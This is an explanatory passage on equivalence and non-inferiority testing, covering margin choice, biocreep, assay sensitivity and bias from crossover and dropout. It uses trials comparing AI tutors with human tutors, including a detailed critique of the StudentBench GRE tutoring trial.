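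That extra caution offers some protection if the old results no longer apply. The agency may accept the synthesis approach for showing that a drug beats a placebo if researchers require the drug to preserve well over 0% of the comparator's effect. It considers the approach unsuitable for a clinical justification because it gives no margin in points that anyone could judge.

A sensible margin can also fail when each new intervention becomes the comparator for the next. Axelsson warns that this can lead to a gradual decline, sometimes called biocreep. Suppose one AI tutor is 4 points worse than a human tutor and passes with a margin of 5. A cheaper AI tutor is 4 points worse than the first and passes too, but it is 8 points worse than the human tutor, which in this example is no better than having no tutor. The district can prevent this by comparing each new AI tutor with a human one.

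### Where 0.25 SD came from

When researchers lack a natural unit or earlier evidence, they often take a margin in SD units from the literature. Northcutt and colleagues used 0.25 SD of students' learning gains, or 4.09 percentage points. They justified this margin as consistent with two earlier analyses, one of reading comprehension by Schwabe and colleagues (2022) and one of psychotherapy.

The psychotherapy analysis, *Psychodynamic Therapy* (Steinert, Munder and colleagues, 2017), pooled 23 trials with 2,751 patients to test whether psychodynamic therapy, which explores unconscious conflicts and patterns in relationships, is equivalent to established treatments. The comparator was a form of CBT in 21 of the trials and medication in the other two.

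Steinert and colleagues acknowledged that the margin had no generally accepted standard. They listed proposals and earlier trials with values from 0.24 to 0.65 SD. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues had proposed the smallest, 0.24, for depression. Because Steinert's analysis covered a range of disorders, her team chose 0.25 and described it as a small effect.

Some of the other values on their list had little to do with patients. The 0.65 follows from an earlier recommendation that trials should have about 30 patients per group, and is roughly the smallest difference a trial of that size can reliably detect. One trial's margin of 0.26 SD stood for £150, and another's of 0.52 SD stood for 0.75 units of body mass index. A clinic might have different reasons for ignoring a small difference in cost than for ignoring a small difference in weight, even though SD units make the margins look comparable.

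Steinert and colleagues narrowly found equivalence. Negative values in their results favour the comparator. The table also includes *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis of four trials with 592 people, which used an equivalence margin of 0.24.

| Analysis | Estimate (SD) | 90% interval | Margin used | Smallest passing margin |
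|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinert and colleagues, end of treatment | −0.153 | −0.227 to −0.079 | 0.25 | 0.227 |
| The same, adjusted for unpublished studies | −0.176 | −0.246 to −0.106 | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| Steinert and colleagues, follow-up | −0.049 | −0.137 to +0.039 | 0.25 | 0.137 |
| 2026 meta-analysis, end of treatment | 0.08 | −0.064 to +0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The adjusted result passes at a margin of 0.25 but would have failed at the 0.24 that Cuijpers and colleagues proposed. Steinert and colleagues set their margin in advance, so there is no reason to suspect that they rounded up to get this result. Still, whether the result passes depends on the margin's second decimal, and nobody could measure the margin that precisely. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review of psychotherapy research, calls a threshold of about 0.25 "somewhat arbitrary in nature".

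The 2026 analysis passed because it used a 90% interval. Its 95% interval extended to 0.26, so it would have failed the European Medicines Agency's stricter standard.

### The dispute over 0.25 SD

Rief and Hofmann (2018), in *Some problems with non-inferiority tests in psychotherapy research*, argue that a margin of 0.25 SD is far too generous. They say a margin is meaningless without reference to how well the comparator works. They cite a median benefit over placebo of 0.37 SD for commonly used medicines. A treatment 0.25 SD worse than such a medicine would preserve only (0.37 − 0.25)/0.37, or 32%, of the medicine's effect. For psychological treatments of depression, they put the share preserved at 53%. They recommend preserving at least 90%, which would mean a margin of at most 0.05 SD if the comparator's effect is 0.50 SD.

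Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, who had worked on the 2017 analysis, replied in *Equivalence and non-inferiority testing in psychotherapy research* (2018). They point out that the median margin in 332 medical trials was 0.50 SD and that only 12% used 0.25 or less. They also cite a recommendation of 0.23 SD to keep treatments from getting worse over a series of trials. A margin of 0.25 is therefore strict compared with most of the medical trials, though slightly looser than the recommended 0.23 and the 0.24 for depression.

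Leichsenring and colleagues also object that a margin of 0.05 would be impractical, since they calculate that a non-inferiority trial would need 6,281 patients in each group. On a common depression scale, the margin would be only 0.28 points, which they consider too little to matter to patients.

A patient would probably not notice a change of 0.28 points, but an average change of that size would also arise if one patient in 36 ended up 10 points worse. In their response, *Limitations of equivalence and noninferiority trials*, Rief and Hofmann argue on ethical grounds that it is not justifiable to recommend a treatment that is 10% or 20% less effective than the best available one.

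That position seems too strict when the best treatment is unavailable to many people. Someone on a long waiting list might reasonably prefer a treatment that works 80% as well and can start tomorrow. But Rief and Hofmann are right to relate the margin to the comparator's effect. Wider margins are common, but that is weak evidence that they are harmless, because many non-inferiority trials don't explain their margins.

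The regulators' half rule falls between the two positions. Rief and Hofmann's figure of 53% implies an effect of about 0.53 SD for psychological treatments of depression. Half of that is 0.27, so a margin of 0.25 just satisfies the rule, though it might not if researchers used the lower limit of the effect estimate, as they should. For a medicine with an effect of 0.37 SD, half is less than 0.19, so a margin of 0.25 is too wide.

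The two sides also disagreed about what Steinert and colleagues had found. Rief and Hofmann were astonished that the same analysis showed both a significant disadvantage for psychodynamic therapy and its non-inferiority. Leichsenring and colleagues called the claim of a significant disadvantage "simply wrong", because the analysis had tested equivalence. But the 90% interval and the 95% interval (about −0.24 to −0.07) both exclude zero. Psychodynamic therapy did somewhat worse, but by less than the margin. These two findings are compatible, as they were in the district's trial with 5,000 students per group, which found a significant gap of 1 point.

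### Is 0.25 SD small in education?

A student who falls by 0.25 SD moves from the 50th percentile to about the 40th. Few parents would consider that negligible.

A margin of 0.25 SD is about four times the average effect in the 141 large school trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis examined. US pupils' reading scores rise by about 0.23 SD between sixth and seventh grade, so an AI tutor could count as equivalent to a human tutor under this margin even if its pupils ended up a whole year of reading progress behind the human tutor's pupils at that age.

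Axelsson suggests checking a margin against the gains that researchers consider noteworthy. If a gain of 0.15 SD is noteworthy in a trial of a new programme, it would be irrational to dismiss a loss of the same size in an equivalence trial. By this standard, a margin of 0.25 SD is hard to defend for a tutoring programme that lasts a school year and ends with a standardised test.

The comparison is less suitable for short experiments. Students often show larger gains on a test of what they have just practised than on a broad examination months later, so a difference of 0.25 SD may matter less in a short experiment. A better benchmark is how much a human tutor raises scores on the same test compared with no tutoring. With a margin of 0.25 SD, an AI tutor would have to preserve at least three quarters of that benefit if it is 1 SD, but only a sixth if it is 0.3 SD.

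Researchers also have to say which SD they mean. Steinert and colleagues mostly divided differences in final scores by the spread of those scores, while Northcutt and colleagues used the spread of learning gains, the difference between each student's scores before and after tutoring. These can differ considerably. If scores have the same SD before and after, and r is the correlation between them,

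SD of gains = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − r)).

A margin of 0.25 SD of the gains, borrowed from psychotherapy, can represent quite different amounts of learning, depending on how strongly the first and second test scores correlate. Suppose scores on the district's test have an SD of 20 points both times. With a correlation of 0.8, gains would have an SD of 12.6 points, and the margin would be 3.2 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the SD of the gains would be 20 points and the margin 5 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be 5.9 points.

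### Margins that change with the sample

A margin in SD units has another weakness if researchers calculate the SD from the trial's own data. They don't know how many points the margin is until the trial is over.

Liou and colleagues set their trial's margin at 0.35 SD, which came to 1.47 points with the SD of 4.2 they expected. The actual SDs were 3.42 at the end of treatment and 3.65 at the later follow-up, so the margins shrank to 1.20 and 1.28 points. Music therapy still passed the test, although it was stricter than planned.

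A margin set in standard deviations (SDs) can also make equivalence easier to claim, because it widens when scores vary more. Suppose students with the AI tutor truly score 6 points lower than students with a human tutor. On the district's test, which has an SD of 20 points, a margin of 0.25 SD is 5 points, so the AI tutor is not equivalent. If careless marking adds random errors and raises the SD to 30, the margin grows to 7.5 points and the same 6-point loss counts as equivalent.

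When the margin is fixed in points, a noisy test makes equivalence harder to show, so researchers have a reason to measure carefully. A margin in the sample's own SD units removes that reason, because noise increases the SD and so widens the margin in points. The district would need 274 students per group for 80% power at 0.25 SD, however noisy the test was. A more varied sample also widens the margin in points, because a trial with both struggling and advanced students has a larger SD than one with only average students.

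The estimated SD also varies by chance. With 50 students per group, a margin of 0.25 SD that should be 5 points could easily come out between 4.3 and 5.7. The standard test ignores this variation and treats the margin as fixed.

Researchers can avoid these problems by taking the SD from earlier data and converting the margin into points before the trial starts. Liou and colleagues could have kept their margin of 1.47 points. A margin in points is also easier to discuss, since a teacher can judge how much 5 points on a familiar test matter but probably has no view on 0.25 SD.

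### Margins chosen after the results

The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages researchers from setting or changing a margin after a trial, because it is hard to prove that the data did not influence the choice.

The interval in the district's trial ended at −3.3, so a company that had seen the result could be tempted to argue that 3.5 points was the natural margin. If it always chose a margin just wide enough to contain the interval, every trial would show equivalence.

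A company can also raise the error rate by widening the margin after a failed test. Suppose that 4 points is the smallest loss that matters to the district, and that students with the AI tutor really score 4 points lower. With 400 students per group and a margin of 4 points, the company would wrongly show equivalence in 5% of trials. If it widened the margin to 5 points whenever the first test failed, the rate would rise to 17%. If it was willing to widen the margin up to 7 points, the rate would be 68%.

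Researchers may have an honest reason for choosing a margin after seeing their results. They may have planned to look for a difference, found none, and only then wondered how large a difference they could rule out. They can answer that question without choosing a margin by reporting the confidence interval or the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass, so that readers can apply their own standard.

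The European Medicines Agency wants companies to base their conclusions on the margin they set in advance, not on the interval they observed. Drawing a conclusion from the interval amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails. If a trial also tests secondary outcomes in a planned sequence, this repeated testing can raise the overall risk of a false conclusion, so companies that intend to draw conclusions from the interval should include them in the plan.

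For a trial with one main outcome, a reader can safely use the smallest margin at which the trial passes the equivalence test to see how large a difference the data rule out. A company that calculated this margin for ten outcomes and advertised only the smallest would mislead its customers, even if every calculation was correct.

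## Can two interventions pass as equivalent when neither works?

Yes, because an equivalence test compares two interventions only with each other, so it cannot show whether either is better than nothing. Suppose the school district's students would have averaged 60 points without any tutoring. If 400 students with the AI tutor averaged 59 and 400 with the human tutor averaged 60, the tutors would still pass as equivalent within a margin of 5 points. That finding would be correct, but the district would be wasting its money on either tutor.

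The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds one treatment superior has shown that it can detect a difference, but a finding of equivalence does not show this. A superiority trial that lacks assay sensitivity will probably miss a real benefit, while an equivalence trial that lacks it can make an ineffective treatment look as good as an effective one.

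Improvement during a trial does not show that either intervention works. Students might gain 10 points between the first test and the last because of their ordinary lessons, or because they have seen similar questions before. The FDA therefore wants researchers to measure a comparator's effect against a control group rather than as a change from the start of the trial.

### Comparators that do not always work

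Robert Temple and Susan Ellenberg of the FDA made this argument in a series of papers around 2000. *Unethical placebo controls* (Howick, 2017) summarises their main example, the SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Temple and Ellenberg considered SSRIs effective, yet trials sometimes fail to show that these drugs are better than a placebo. If a new drug matches an SSRI in a trial without a placebo group, nobody can tell whether the SSRI worked in that trial.

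The FDA lists depression and anxiety among the conditions for which trials cannot reliably show that established drugs beat a placebo. Both are obvious targets for AI therapists. With many infections, an effective drug cures far more patients than would recover untreated in the same time, so matching an established antibiotic is much better evidence of a benefit than matching an established drug for depression or anxiety.

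Howick objects that Temple and Ellenberg confuse a property of trials with a property of treatments. When an SSRI fails to beat a placebo, the trial may be at fault, but the drug may also do little for those patients. Which explanation is right affects what researchers should do next, since a better trial cannot make an ineffective comparator work. Under either explanation, though, finding a new treatment equivalent to the SSRI in that trial gives no assurance that the new treatment helps.

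Howick's stronger objection is that a new treatment that beats the established one must have some benefit, provided that the established one does no harm. In Rahman and colleagues' trial of therapy for perinatal depression, significantly more women had recovered three months after birth with the app-assisted version than with the established programme. This is evidence of a benefit even without an untreated group. At six months the difference was no longer significant, so a claim of benefit then depends more heavily on the established programme having worked.

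Researchers who rely on earlier trials of the comparator assume that its effect in the new trial is similar to its effect in those trials. The European Medicines Agency calls this the constancy assumption. The district's human tutor raised scores by 8 points in earlier trials. If the students in the new trial are already well taught, the same tutor might add only 2 points. An AI tutor 4 points worse than the human tutor would then leave students 2 points below where they would have been without tutoring, and would still be within the 5-point margin.

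An effect can also change when researchers measure it over a different period. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the hypothetical example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months and 88% over six. A new vaccine that exactly matched it in a six-month trial would also be 88% effective, but researchers who relied on the original vaccine's two-month result would conclude that the new one was 95% effective.

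Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, tested the constancy assumption in 236 meta-analyses with 2,489 trials. They compared the effect in the latest trial of each treatment with the pooled effect in the earlier ones, and concluded that the latest effect was about 12% smaller. That figure is rough, since it comes from a regression coefficient of 0.88 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.01) in a model that also adjusts for the trials' dates.

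If the human tutor's benefit fell by 12%, it would drop from 8 points to about 7, which a cautious margin could allow for. The benefits of individual comparators may fall much further. The earlier results and the trials' dates together explained only half of the variation in the latest trials' effects, though some of the rest was presumably sampling error.

When a trial has no untreated group, the European Medicines Agency expects companies to compare the comparator's results, the participants' characteristics, the protocol deviations and the missing data with those of earlier trials. Axelsson adds that good evidence must already support the comparator. A match between two experimental therapies would typically add little knowledge.

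### Adding an untreated group

The district could check more directly by randomly assigning some students to no tutoring. The table shows three possible results with 400 students in each group. In every row, students average 59 points with the AI tutor and 60 with the human tutor, so the tutors always pass as equivalent.

| Average without tutoring | Human tutor's benefit (95% interval) | AI tutor's benefit (95% interval) | Conclusion |
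|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | +8 (5.2 to 10.8) | +7 (4.2 to 9.8) | Both tutors help |
| 57 | +3 (0.2 to 5.8) | +2 (−0.8 to 4.8) | The human tutor helps, but the trial does not show that the AI tutor does |
| 60 | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | −1 (−3.8 to 1.8) | The trial does not show that either tutor helps |

The untreated group provides a check on both assumptions. If the human tutor beats no tutoring, the trial can detect a benefit of that size. If the benefit is also close to the 8 points found earlier, constancy is plausible. The interval in the bottom row rules out a benefit of 8 points, so the district should not rely on the earlier trials.

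The untreated group can be smaller than the others. With 400 students assigned to each tutor and 100 to none, the trial would still have about 95% power to detect an 8-point benefit.

In medicine, ethical objections to withholding a known treatment often rule out a third group. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of drug trials, found that few of them included a placebo group. The European Medicines Agency thinks such a group might be justified when a disease is transient or progresses slowly, if patients receive a placebo for a limited time and then switch to treatment. The ethical problem is usually smaller in education, since most students have no private tutor anyway, and Northcutt and colleagues included a control group in StudentBench.

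Axelsson also points out that researchers may not know which parts of a psychotherapy are active, and that convincing placebos are hard to make for treatments other than drugs. A placebo for acupuncture, for example, may need needles that do not penetrate the skin. Researchers often compare therapies with a waiting list instead. This can show that a therapy is better than waiting, but part of the benefit may come from attention or from the expectation of getting better. This evidence may be enough for a clinic whose patients would otherwise wait, but it does not show that an AI therapist's particular techniques work.

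### Would no treatment have passed too?

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, propose a simple check for equivalence claims. They study AI systems that simulate the participants in an experiment, so their results are not evidence about AI tutors or therapists. Researchers hope to use such simulations to predict how people will respond to an intervention such as a persuasive message. They may validate a simulation by showing that the intervention has equivalent effects on simulated and human participants.

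Shao and colleagues calculate whether a fixed prediction of zero effect, which they call the zero reference, would have passed the same test. It passes if

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ,

where b is the estimated effect in the human experiment, SE is its standard error and δ is the margin. When the human effect is small and precisely measured, predicting that nothing happens is close enough to pass. Researchers can work this out before they run a simulation.

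The team applied the check to GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from 51 survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 SD. GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, and the zero reference also passed on 42 of those. A simulation that ignored the treatments but had the same random noise as GPT-4 would pass about 61 times on average, so the number of passes is not evidence that GPT-4 predicted anything. The 16 effects where GPT-4 passed and the zero reference failed are better evidence, because the simulation would average only 1.58 such passes.

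A simulation can also match people on one outcome but not another. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate 4,003 Americans who took part in an experiment about global warming. Some participants read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight it. The message's simulated effect on intentions to speak up was equivalent to the human effect, which was almost zero. But the message shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 SD, and the simulated people's beliefs by only 0.065 SD.

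In a trial of tutors, the zero reference corresponds to having no tutor. If the 90% interval for the human tutor's benefit lies entirely inside the margin, no tutoring would pass as equivalent to human tutoring, so passing the test would not show that an AI tutor helps. The district's margin avoids this problem because the earlier trials estimated the human tutor's benefit at 6 to 10 points.

Pardos and Bhandari calculated the power of their study of ChatGPT's hints using a difference of 0.5 SD, or about 22 percentage points. With that as the equivalence margin, giving participants no hints would probably have passed as equivalent to giving them human hints. Participants gained 9.7 points more with human hints than with none, and a rough reconstruction from the p-value puts the upper end of the 90% interval for that difference at about 19 points, inside the margin.

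Shao and colleagues' check uses an effect that the human experiment measured against its own control group. A trial that compares only an AI tutor with a human tutor provides no such estimate, so researchers have to take the human tutor's benefit from earlier trials and assume it is the same in the new one.

### Flaws that hide a real difference

Two tutors can also pass as equivalent because the trial hides a real difference. The table gives the probability of wrongly showing equivalence at the 5% level, assuming that students truly score 6 points lower with the AI tutor, which is outside the 5-point margin, and that the standard deviation stays at 20.

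| What happens in the trial | Gap that remains | 400 students per group | 5,000 students per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 6 points | 1% | almost 0% |
| One student in ten in each group uses the other tutor instead | 4.8 points | 7% | 13% |
| A quarter of each group drop out, and researchers fill in their scores from before the tutoring | 4.5 points | 10% | 35% |
| A third of each group never attend a session | 4 points | 17% | 80% |
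| Half of each group would get full marks with either tutor | 3 points | 41% | almost 100% |

Recruiting more students makes these errors more likely. A larger trial measures the shrunken gap more precisely and correctly shows that it is less than 5 points, even though the real gap between the tutors is 5 points or more.

Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that if 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the risk of falsely claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Crossover could be common in trials of AI, because students assigned to a human tutor can use a chatbot at home without telling anyone.

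A test can be too easy to show a difference between two interventions. In the LearnLM Team's trial, over 90% of pupils corrected their mistake with either kind of tutor, which left little room for a difference. Shao and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated group discussion with 30 facts to mention. Without a facilitator, the simulated groups already mentioned 27.24 facts on average, so a facilitator could add at most 2.76, which is less than the 2.9 a facilitator added in human groups.

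An outcome can also be insensitive because most people would recover anyway, or because it depends mainly on something other than the treatment. Mo and colleagues warn that trials of even ineffective malaria drugs could show excellent results in adults from endemic areas, who commonly recover without help. They also criticise comparing drugs for irregular heartbeat in intensive care by deaths within 30 days, since many of those patients die of other causes.

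Random errors in a numerical score make equivalence harder to show when the margin is in points, but errors in a yes-or-no outcome make it easier by shrinking the measured difference. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a human therapist and 50% with an AI one, and assessors misjudge a fifth of those who recovered and a fifth of those who did not. The recorded rates would be 56% and 50%, so a difference of 10 percentage points would look like 6.

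Poor delivery can also erase a difference. Axelsson recommends that researchers document whether staff were competent, had adequate time and equipment, and followed the key procedures. If a company compares its AI tutor with badly trained human tutors, it may find equivalence because the human tutoring was poor. If the study's conditions are much better than those in ordinary schools, the results may not apply there.

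Students and patients usually know whether they are working with a human, so full blinding is rarely possible. Axelsson suggests measuring patients' expectations and using assessors who do not know which treatment each patient received. Blinding the assessors keeps them from favoring one treatment, but the FDA says that assessors who know everyone in the trial is receiving a treatment may still tend to rate everyone as improved.

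Researchers who run a trial to find a difference have a strong reason to prevent such flaws, because most of these flaws make a difference harder to detect. The FDA notes that this incentive can be much weaker when researchers hope to find no difference.

### Whose results count?

Researchers usually analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they actually received. This intention-to-treat analysis keeps the groups comparable. It is also cautious in a superiority trial, because participants who skip or switch treatments generally make a real difference look smaller. In an equivalence trial, a smaller apparent difference makes it more likely that two treatments will pass as equivalent when they are not.

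The alternative is a per-protocol analysis, which includes only the people who followed the plan, and they may differ from those who did not. Suppose the AI tutor is 6 points worse for every student, and the weakest fifth of its students give up and switch to a human tutor.

| Analysis | AI group | Human group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone had kept their assigned tutor | 54 | 60 | −6 |
| Intention-to-treat | 55.2 | 60 | −4.8 |
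| Per-protocol | 58 | 60 | −2 |

Both analyses understate the gap, and the per-protocol analysis does so more because it removes the weakest students from the AI group only. Two analyses that agree may therefore share a bias. Mo and colleagues describe a trial that compared reducing medication with continuing it in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. In the reduction group, 37% stayed on the full dose, mostly because their disease was poorly controlled, and 15% of the continuation group reduced their dose. Both analyses supported non-inferiority, but both were probably biased towards it.

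The direction of the bias depends on why students leave and what they do next. If the students who abandoned the AI tutor got no tutoring, the intention-to-treat gap would usually grow, making a false pass less likely. If students left for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a timetable clash, their leaving would not bias the per-protocol estimate.

The European Medicines Agency's draft now advises against using per-protocol analyses by default. Mo and colleagues recommend statistical methods that account for who received which treatment. One of them, instrumental variable estimation, divides the intention-to-treat gap by the difference between the groups in the share of students who used the AI tutor. In the example this is −4.8/0.8, which recovers the true gap of −6. The method assumes that assignment affects scores only through the tutor a student uses, and it widens the confidence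 interval.

Which gap matters depends on whether the district will keep its human tutors. If it keeps them for students who dislike the AI tutor, −4.8 is a fair estimate of the result. If it dismisses them, nobody will be able to switch, and the loss will be 6 points.

Missing scores also need care. Axelsson warns that carrying forward a participant's last score to replace missing ones often moves the estimated gap towards zero and makes the confidence interval too narrow. For the main analysis of an equivalence trial, the European Medicines Agency rejects methods that fill in missing results in both groups from the same distribution, since these also make the groups look more alike.

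### Successive replacements

Biocreep, the gradual decline through successive comparisons, is a risk even when each loss is small. Suppose a company replaces its AI tutor with a cheaper version every year, and each version is truly 2 points worse than the one before. With 400 students per group and a margin of 5 points, each version has about a 68% chance of passing against its predecessor. If the first version is 2 points worse than a human tutor, four versions in a row have a 22% chance of passing. The fourth would be 8 points worse than the human tutor and would have almost no chance of passing in a direct comparison.

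The regulators' half rule does not prevent the decline, because a benefit of 8 points can still fall to 4, then 2, then 1 if researchers apply the rule to each new comparator. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that on average the margins do not protect against a loss of effect.

Poor adherence speeds up the decline. Mo and colleagues describe a simulation of four successive treatments, each 10 percentage points less effective than the last, with a margin of 10 points. When everyone followed the protocol, even the first had only a 2% chance of being accepted. When 30% of each group crossed over to the other treatment, the fourth had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard, although it was 40 points less effective than the original. This implies that each of the four had roughly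 an even chance of passing its trial.

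## Did AI tutors match human tutors in the StudentBench trial?

On average, the AI tutors matched the human tutors within the margin that Northcutt and colleagues chose. Students who spent an hour with an AI tutor improved by 0.58 percentage points less than those who spent it with an expert human tutor. The 90% confidence interval, from −2.18 to +1.03, lies well inside the margin of 4.09 points. The evidence is weaker for the verbal half of the test and for individual AI tutors, and the whole comparison depends on 140 sessions with human tutors.

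### How the trial worked

Handshake AI, part of the student careers company Handshake, ran and funded the trial in the summer of 2026. It invited about 70,000 randomly chosen students and paid participants $50, whatever they scored. The analysis covers 2,383 adults with a median age of 21. Of these, 86 took part twice, once for each section of the GRE, which makes 2,469 sessions. Each session had four steps:

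1. The student took a 27-question test in either Quantitative (mathematics) or Verbal.
2. The student spent about five minutes reviewing mistakes.
3. The student spent an hour with an AI tutor or a human tutor, or, in the control group, watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE.
4. The student took a second test on the same topics with different questions.

Former GRE question writers wrote new questions because AI models may have seen old ones in training. About half of the students took the two tests in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would not look like learning. The learning gain is the second score minus the first, in percentage points. One question is worth 3.7 points.

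The 13 AI tutors in each section ranged from Google's small open-weight model Gemma 4 31B to OpenAI's expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. They planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and chatted with the student by text, and nobody checked their messages first. The human tutors taught by video call. Each had written GRE questions for ETS (the test's owner) or Kaplan (a test-preparation company), or had tutored for the GRE for at least five years. Every tutor, AI or human, knew which questions the student had got wrong, and none saw the second test.

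| Condition | Sessions | Gain over control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 2,139 | 6.15 | 4.08 to 8.21 |
| Human tutor | 140 | 7.04 | 3.88 to 10.20 |

Students in the 190 control sessions gained an average of 7.8 points without tutoring, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and become used to the format. Both kinds of tutoring clearly added to that gain, which gives the trial the assay sensitivity that a comparison of two tutors alone would lack.

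The videos would have failed an equivalence test against human tutors. The 90% confidence interval for the human tutors' advantage, roughly calculated from the reported interval, is 4.4 to 9.7 points, entirely above the margin.

The combined result (p = 0.015) also passes at the 2.5% error level that European regulators propose for medicines, and with a stricter margin of 0.20 SD. The smallest margin it could have passed is 2.18 points (0.13 SD), a little over half a question.

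### How much of the human tutors' benefit could an AI tutor lose?

Northcutt and colleagues took their margin from research on other subjects. At 4.09 points, it is 58% of the 7.04-point benefit they estimated for human GRE tutoring, so an AI tutor could provide less than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. If the true benefit were only 3.88 points, the bottom of its interval, an AI tutor no better than unrelated videos would be within the margin.

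The next table shows the regulators' half rule applied to the lower limit of the human tutors' benefit, which is the usual method, and to the estimated benefit, which is more lenient. The last column excludes the 86 students who took part twice. Without them, the 90% interval runs from −1.62 to +1.52.

| Requirement | Largest loss allowed | All participants | Without repeat participants |
|---|---|---|---|
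| Margin of 0.25 SD | 4.09 | Pass | Pass |
| Keep half of the estimated benefit | 3.52 | Pass | Pass |
| Keep half of the lower limit | 1.94 | Fail | Pass |

The AI tutors fail narrowly, since the interval reaches only 0.24 points beyond the limit. They pass when repeat participants are excluded, but that result is just as fragile. A 95% interval would extend down to about −2.0, and the AI tutors would fail.

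The AI tutors preserved an estimated 87% of the human tutors' benefit (6.15/7.04). This share can be estimated directly because students in the control group took the same tests in the same months. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the sessions as independent, rules out shares below about 60%. This is good evidence that the AI tutors kept most of the benefit, and the share is easier to interpret than a margin in SD units.

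### Quantitative passed and Verbal did not

| Section | AI minus human | 90% interval | Margin | TOST p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | +0.88 | −1.80 to +3.56 | 4.14 | 0.028 |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | 3.89 | 0.085 |
| Combined | −0.58 | −2.18 to +1.03 | 4.09 | 0.015 |

The combined difference averages the two sections, so a small AI advantage in Quantitative partly offsets a larger shortfall in Verbal. The GRE reports the two scores separately, so the advantage in Quantitative doesn't help a student who needs a better Verbal score.

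In Verbal, the whole interval lies below zero, which is some evidence that the human tutors were better. It only just excludes zero, so an ordinary test for a difference would give a p-value slightly under 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A team that treated a non-significant difference as a match would have claimed one in Verbal as well. Verbal failed the equivalence test, but this result again depended on the margin, since Verbal would have passed with a margin of 0.28 SD.

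One section passed and the other failed, but this does not show that AI tutors compare worse with humans in Verbal than in Quantitative. When Northcutt and colleagues tested this directly, the human advantage was 2.76 points larger in Verbal, with a 95% interval from −2.38 to +7.90, so the difference between the sections could be large or absent.

They also divided the two sections into seven domains, such as algebra and reading comprehension, and report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of them. One might see this result even if no AI tutor were better than the humans. Suppose that all 13 AI tutors and the human tutors were equally good and taught equally many students. Each of the 14 groups would then have the same chance of coming first in a domain, so the best AI tutor would beat the humans 13 times out of 14, or in an average of 6.5 domains out of seven. The groups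 in the trial were roughly similar in size.

### A comparison with 140 human sessions

The number of participants makes the trial look more precise than it is, because the uncertainty in the AI–human difference comes almost entirely from the smaller human group. The trial had 140 sessions with human tutors and 2,139 with AI tutors, and adding any number of AI sessions would reduce the standard error of the difference by at most about 3%.

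Nine human tutors taught the 61 Quantitative sessions, and nine taught the 79 Verbal ones. Students who share a tutor provide less information than the same number of students with separate tutors. Students who took part twice can also link one tutor's students to another's. Northcutt and colleagues treated all linked sessions as one cluster, which left only seven clusters of human sessions, and the largest held 102 of the 140.

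With so few clusters, the standard error is a poor estimate, so the test needs a stricter cutoff. The cutoff depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the standard error is based on. A large trial has hundreds, and its estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. StudentBench had 1.59 effective degrees of freedom for this comparison, which raises the cutoff to about 3.50 standard errors. The published interval and p-values already account for this.

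Even with the penalty, the interval may be too narrow. It extends 1.6 points to each side of the estimate, and dividing that by 3.50 gives a standard error of about 0.46 points. The average gain with a human tutor was 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from 12.4 to 17.3, which implies a standard error of about 1.25 points for that group. A difference between two separate groups should not be nearly three times as precise as the average of one of them.

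The likely cause is the large cluster. The method estimates uncertainty from how far each cluster departs from the fitted model, but this cluster largely determines the model's human average, so it can hardly depart from that average. Northcutt and colleagues used a version of the method that corrects for this on average, but with so little information the correction can still be far off. They acknowledge that "the small-sample approximation remains uncertain". When they left out repeat participants, the degrees of freedom rose to 7.44 and the implied standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.84. Losing 22 of the 140 human sessions should have increased the standard error by less than a tenth, so the original estimate was probably too low.

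Combining the 1.25 with the small uncertainty in the AI average gives a more cautious standard error of about 1.30. The table shows how the conclusion would change.

| Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 90% interval | Within 4.09 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (published analysis) | 1.59 | −2.18 to +1.03 | Yes |
| 1.30 | Very many | −2.7 to +1.6 | Yes |
| 1.30 | 7.44 | −3.0 to +1.9 | Yes |
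| 1.30 | 1.59 | −5.1 to +4.0 | No |

Equivalence fails only if the larger standard error is combined with the smallest number of degrees of freedom. That combination is probably too strict, because the larger standard error treats the sessions as independent, so the small number of clusters does not affect it. However, a standard error of 1.30 would be too small if the human tutors differed much in skill. The combined claim is therefore reasonably well supported at a margin of about 4 points, but p = 0.015 suggests more precision than the human sessions can provide. At a margin of 2 points, the data are too limited to decide.

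### Checks in both directions

Northcutt and colleagues repeated the combined analysis, leaving out a different human tutor each time. They found equivalence every time, so the result did not depend on any single tutor.

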